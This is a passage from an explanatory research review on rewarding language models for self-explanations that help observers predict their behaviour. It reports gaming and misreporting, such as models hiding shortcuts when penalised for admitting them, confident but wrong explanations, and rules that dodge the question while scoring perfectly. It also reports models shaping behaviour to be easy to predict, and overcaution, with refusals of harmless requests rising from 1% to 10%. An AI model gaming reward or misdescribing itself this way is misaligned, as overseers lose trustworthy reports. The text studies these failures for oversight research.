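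Hase and Potts mainly measure how well the observer detects such influence. They multiply the share of influenced answers that the observer catches by the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly clears, then take the square root. Plain accuracy would be misleading because cues often have no effect, so an observer that always said "no influence" would usually be right. Training raised this measure by 31 to 48 points on four datasets and by about 35 on a fifth. It also worked for kinds of cue not seen in training. Telling a model exactly how the test worked helped much less.

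The reward directly encourages admissions, which seems wiser than penalising them. In October 2026, Google reported that penalising a model for admitting shortcuts in its written reasoning had reduced the admissions more than the shortcuts.

Rewriting also contributed to the improvement. When the researchers used the same reward without rewriting, the model learned much more slowly and did worse on new kinds of cue (67% against 81% with rewriting). Its reasoning also grew from 137 words to 187, whereas with rewriting the length stayed about the same. The rewriter could supply confessions from the start, but the reward alone could reinforce a confession only after the model had produced one.

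The method helped much less on general questions, which another model wrote by altering the original question in various ways. It raised observers' accuracy by about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, the reasoning became more useful, and its advantage over seeing the answer alone rose from 1.5 points to 2.4 on one and 3.0 on the other. On the remaining two, the explanations did not become more informative. Observers who never saw the reasoning improved as well, because the model's answers had become easier to predict.

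Training hardly raised the detection measure for cues *against* an answer, such as a fake note marking an option as incorrect, even when the researchers trained on such cues directly. The measure rose from 53% to 57%, compared with a rise from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer. The model learned its training examples perfectly but did not generalise to new questions.

In another experiment, the researchers put the cue only in the altered question, so the model had to describe in advance how a cue would affect its answer. It ended up guessing which cue to discuss. An explanation can't mention everything that might change the model's answer, so the reward favours writing about whatever the test usually covers. An explanation can be incomplete without losing reward if it omits only influences that the test never covers.

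### Weak observers and strong ones

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) used behaviour that nobody had planted. An AI investigator looked for odd responses to real users' prompts, then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a short program that picks a random number, giving the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. When the investigator renamed the program's "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30.

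The researchers trained two models to imitate thousands of these investigators' reports, so that the models would explain their own behaviour. They then gave the explanations to five observers of different strengths, who had to predict the effect of further edits. Explanations from the untrained models had not helped the observers. Those from the trained models helped the weakest observers but made the strongest less accurate, because the explanations gave specific causes with great confidence and were often wrong.

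We would expect this if observers trust explanations too much. Suppose explanations point to the right prediction 65% of the time and every observer follows them. An observer who would have been right 55% of the time without them gains 10 percentage points of accuracy, while one who would have been right 80% of the time loses 15.

Karvonen and colleagues didn't use any observer's accuracy as a reward, but their result shows a risk for developers who do. A weak observer would have rewarded these explanations despite their errors. A strong observer would have penalised them, but it encourages accuracy more than completeness, because it can fill in gaps and an explainer loses little reward by leaving out what the observer would guess anyway.

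Weaker observers are sometimes better. In the peer-prediction experiments of Qiu and colleagues, small receivers worked better than large ones for penalising deception. There, as with the unreliable explanations, a text hurts a receiver that would have done better without it. The deceptive answers were probably worse than even a weak receiver's own guess, whereas the unreliable explanations were better than a weak observer's guess but worse than a strong one's.

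One precaution is to test explanations on observers that had no part in the training. Mayne and colleagues average over five such observers. Hase and Potts also keep their observer fixed during training, so it can't learn a private code, as the receiver of an autoencoder's texts can. The model could still learn the observer's existing tendencies.

A strong observer may also gain nothing from explanations that were useful in other tests. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 three tools for reading a model's activations, including a natural language autoencoder. None helped it predict the effect of an edit better than it could from the conversation alone. The autoencoder's texts usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the odd behaviour. But for edits that did change the behaviour, they stated that one caused the other only 0.6% of the time. The autoencoder is rewarded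 for rebuilding an activation, which may not require stating causes.

### Behaving in a way that is easy to explain

When a model is rewarded for explanations that help observers predict its next answer, it also controls that answer. It can therefore increase its reward by describing its behaviour better or by behaving in a way that is easier to describe.

In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) imagine a model that says it refuses a request if and only if the request contains the word "bomb". If that is true, an observer can predict every refusal. But the model would refuse to discuss the history of bomb shelters and would help someone make poison. The researchers use the example to illustrate that an explanation can be useful for monitoring even when the policy it describes is bad.

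Some invented numbers show how a reward would compare it with better policies:

| How the model decides what to refuse | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs each request on its merits | 75% | 85% | 10 |
| Refuses anything that sounds risky | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Refuses requests containing "bomb" | 60% | 100% | 40 |

Even if all three explanations are as honest and complete as words allow, the crude rule scores highest whether the developer rewards accuracy or predictive gain. Rewarding accuracy ranks the bland model above the thoughtful one, because the bland model is easier to predict. Rewarding gain reverses that order, because it favours behaviour that surprises an observer who hasn't read the explanation. This is another way for a model to benefit from a bad baseline.

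Hase and Potts faced the second problem because they give extra weight to reasoning that corrects an observer who would otherwise have been wrong. Such corrections usually happen only when a cue has changed the model's answer, so the extra weight rewards the model for following the cue as well as for admitting that it did. With a weight of 5, large models followed cues about as often as before, but a larger weight could make them do so more often.

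### Changing the explanation or the behaviour

In Self-CTRL, a model describes how it handles a kind of request, and separately responds to a request of that kind. A score measures how well the description fits the response. Developers can use the score to train the descriptions, the responses, or both.

The simplest experiment used imaginary coins. Pres and colleagues trained a model to produce flips for 100 named coins, each with its own bias. For half the coins, it learned only from examples of flips and never saw the bias as a number. The researchers then had it state the bias p of 40 of these coins, and rewarded each statement according to a new run of its own flips, with h heads and t tails:

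[h ln p + t ln(1 − p)] / (h + t).

This is the average log score of p as a forecast of each flip. The explanation is a forecast here, so the scoring rule's guarantee applies as long as the flips stay the same. If the model produces 70% heads, its expected score is −0.61 nats per flip for stating 70% and −0.69 for stating 50%.

The reward made the model's statements of the coins' biases more accurate. Their R², which is 1 for perfect statements and 0 for always stating the average bias, rose from −0.23 to 0.65 on the 40 coins. On ten coins left out of this training, it reached 0.64, about the same as for a model that had learned the other coins' true biases directly.

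But a model that could also change its flips would get the highest possible score, zero, by producing only heads and stating 100%. The researchers therefore added a penalty for changing the flips.

They also tried the method on rules about refusing requests, with Llama-3.1-8B. Eight copies of the model with different moral outlooks judged whether each response followed the stated rule. To test the result, a different model, Gemini, wrote borderline requests that Llama would refuse according to the rule. Llama refused 36% of such requests before training and 92% after training on the descriptions alone. The improvement therefore carried over to an observer not involved in the training.

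The next table shows how well Gemini predicted refusals on another set of borderline requests. The middle column follows from the other two:

| What the training changed | Accuracy without the rule | Accuracy with the rule | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73% | 71% | −0.09 |
| The descriptions | 73% | 95% | 0.81 |
| The behaviour | 79% | 72% | −0.29 |

Training the behaviour made the model easier to predict for an observer who had never seen its rule. Pres and colleagues suggest that the untrained rules were so vague that following them pushed the model towards generic caution, which Gemini could already predict. Reading the rule then made Gemini's predictions worse.

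The caution reduced the share of harmful requests that succeeded on a standard test from 15% to 0.5%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 1% to 10%.

Without further constraints, the method tended to produce empty explanations. Models often ended up claiming to follow the principle "be safe" in every situation, which fits almost any behaviour. A model could also be consistent by refusing every request and saying that it does. The researchers therefore asked for specific criteria and, when training the behaviour, also rewarded models for engaging with requests.

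Some rules passed the judges without answering the question. In one example, a user wanted a company policy that gave an AI assistant ultimate control over which projects to prioritise. When asked how it handled requests about human control over AI, the trained model said it would not explain how to hack credit card systems or commit suicide. It then wrote the policy and received a perfect score. The rule may have been true, but it left out how the model handles requests about human control over AI.

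The method also needs requests that the model refuses. Qwen3-8B refused so few requests that a vague rule could score as well as a precise one, and its descriptions improved much less.

### Forecasts that influence their outcome

A forecaster who can influence the outcome may gain by making it easier to predict. The newspaper's forecast of a bank run has this problem, and the coin that always lands heads is an extreme case of it. Oesterheld and colleagues also work out how far the highest-scoring forecast can be from the truth.

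For a yes-or-no event, let r be the reported probability and t the true probability once the report is public. Suppose that raising r by one point raises t by α points. In terms of the bowl-shaped function G, the forecaster expects the height at t of the line that touches the bowl at r:

G(r) + G′(r)(t − r).

The best report is where a small change in r makes no difference to this. Differentiating, and remembering that t changes with r, gives

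r − t = α × G′(r) / G″(r).

The error is the forecaster's influence times the slope of the bowl, divided by its curvature. A steeper slope increases the reward for pushing the outcome towards certainty, and a stronger curvature increases the penalty for misreporting. The error is zero only if the forecaster has no influence or the bowl is flat at the chosen forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for broad classes of smooth random influence, the highest-scoring forecast is almost never accurate unless it is at the edge of the possible range.

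For the Brier score, the ratio of slope to curvature at a forecast of r is r − ½. Suppose a forecast of 70% would be accurate, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises the true probability by 0.3 points. The forecast with the highest expected score is then 85%, which raises the event's probability to 74.5%. Its expected score is −0.402, compared with −0.420 for the accurate forecast.

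With more than two outcomes, the same ratio gives an upper bound on the error when it is calculated with the smallest curvature in any direction. If the influence L is less than 1, there is only one accurate forecast, and its distance from the highest-scoring forecast is at most L/(1 − L) times the ratio. In simulations with five outcomes and random influences, the average straight-line distance between the two forecasts was 0.10 under the Brier score.

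For two outcomes, the payer can make the error as small as desired by choosing a bowl with a low ratio everywhere. The exponential function e^(kr) has a ratio of 1/k, so keeping the error in the example to one point requires a k of 30. But a small misreport then lowers the expected payment about 150 times as much near two thirds as near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with a small error has stakes that vary enormously in this way. An AI trained on such a rule might learn to forecast well only where the stakes are high. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every pattern of influence of a given strength.

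If a model can make any description of its own behaviour true, its actual behaviour t always equals its report r, so it never has to lie. Its expected score is then G(r), which is greatest where the behaviour is certain. The rule therefore rewards the model for being predictable, whether or not the predictable behaviour is good.

Oesterheld and colleagues suggest a different kind of training, in which the forecaster repeatedly chooses the best report as if the outcome were fixed, and the outcome then responds to that report. If this process converges, the final forecast is accurate, and the forecaster has not chosen it for being easy to fulfil. Training only the descriptions in Self-CTRL works similarly, because each description has to fit behaviour the model has already produced.

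Keeping the behaviour fixed is hard in practice because the same network produces both the descriptions and the behaviour. Even when Pres and colleagues trained only the descriptions and penalised other changes, the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell somewhat. Karvonen and colleagues had more success with a similar penalty while training a model to predict the effects of edits to its prompts. The model's ordinary behaviour changed about as little as it would from compressing its weights to save memory, though the penalty did not improve its predictions.
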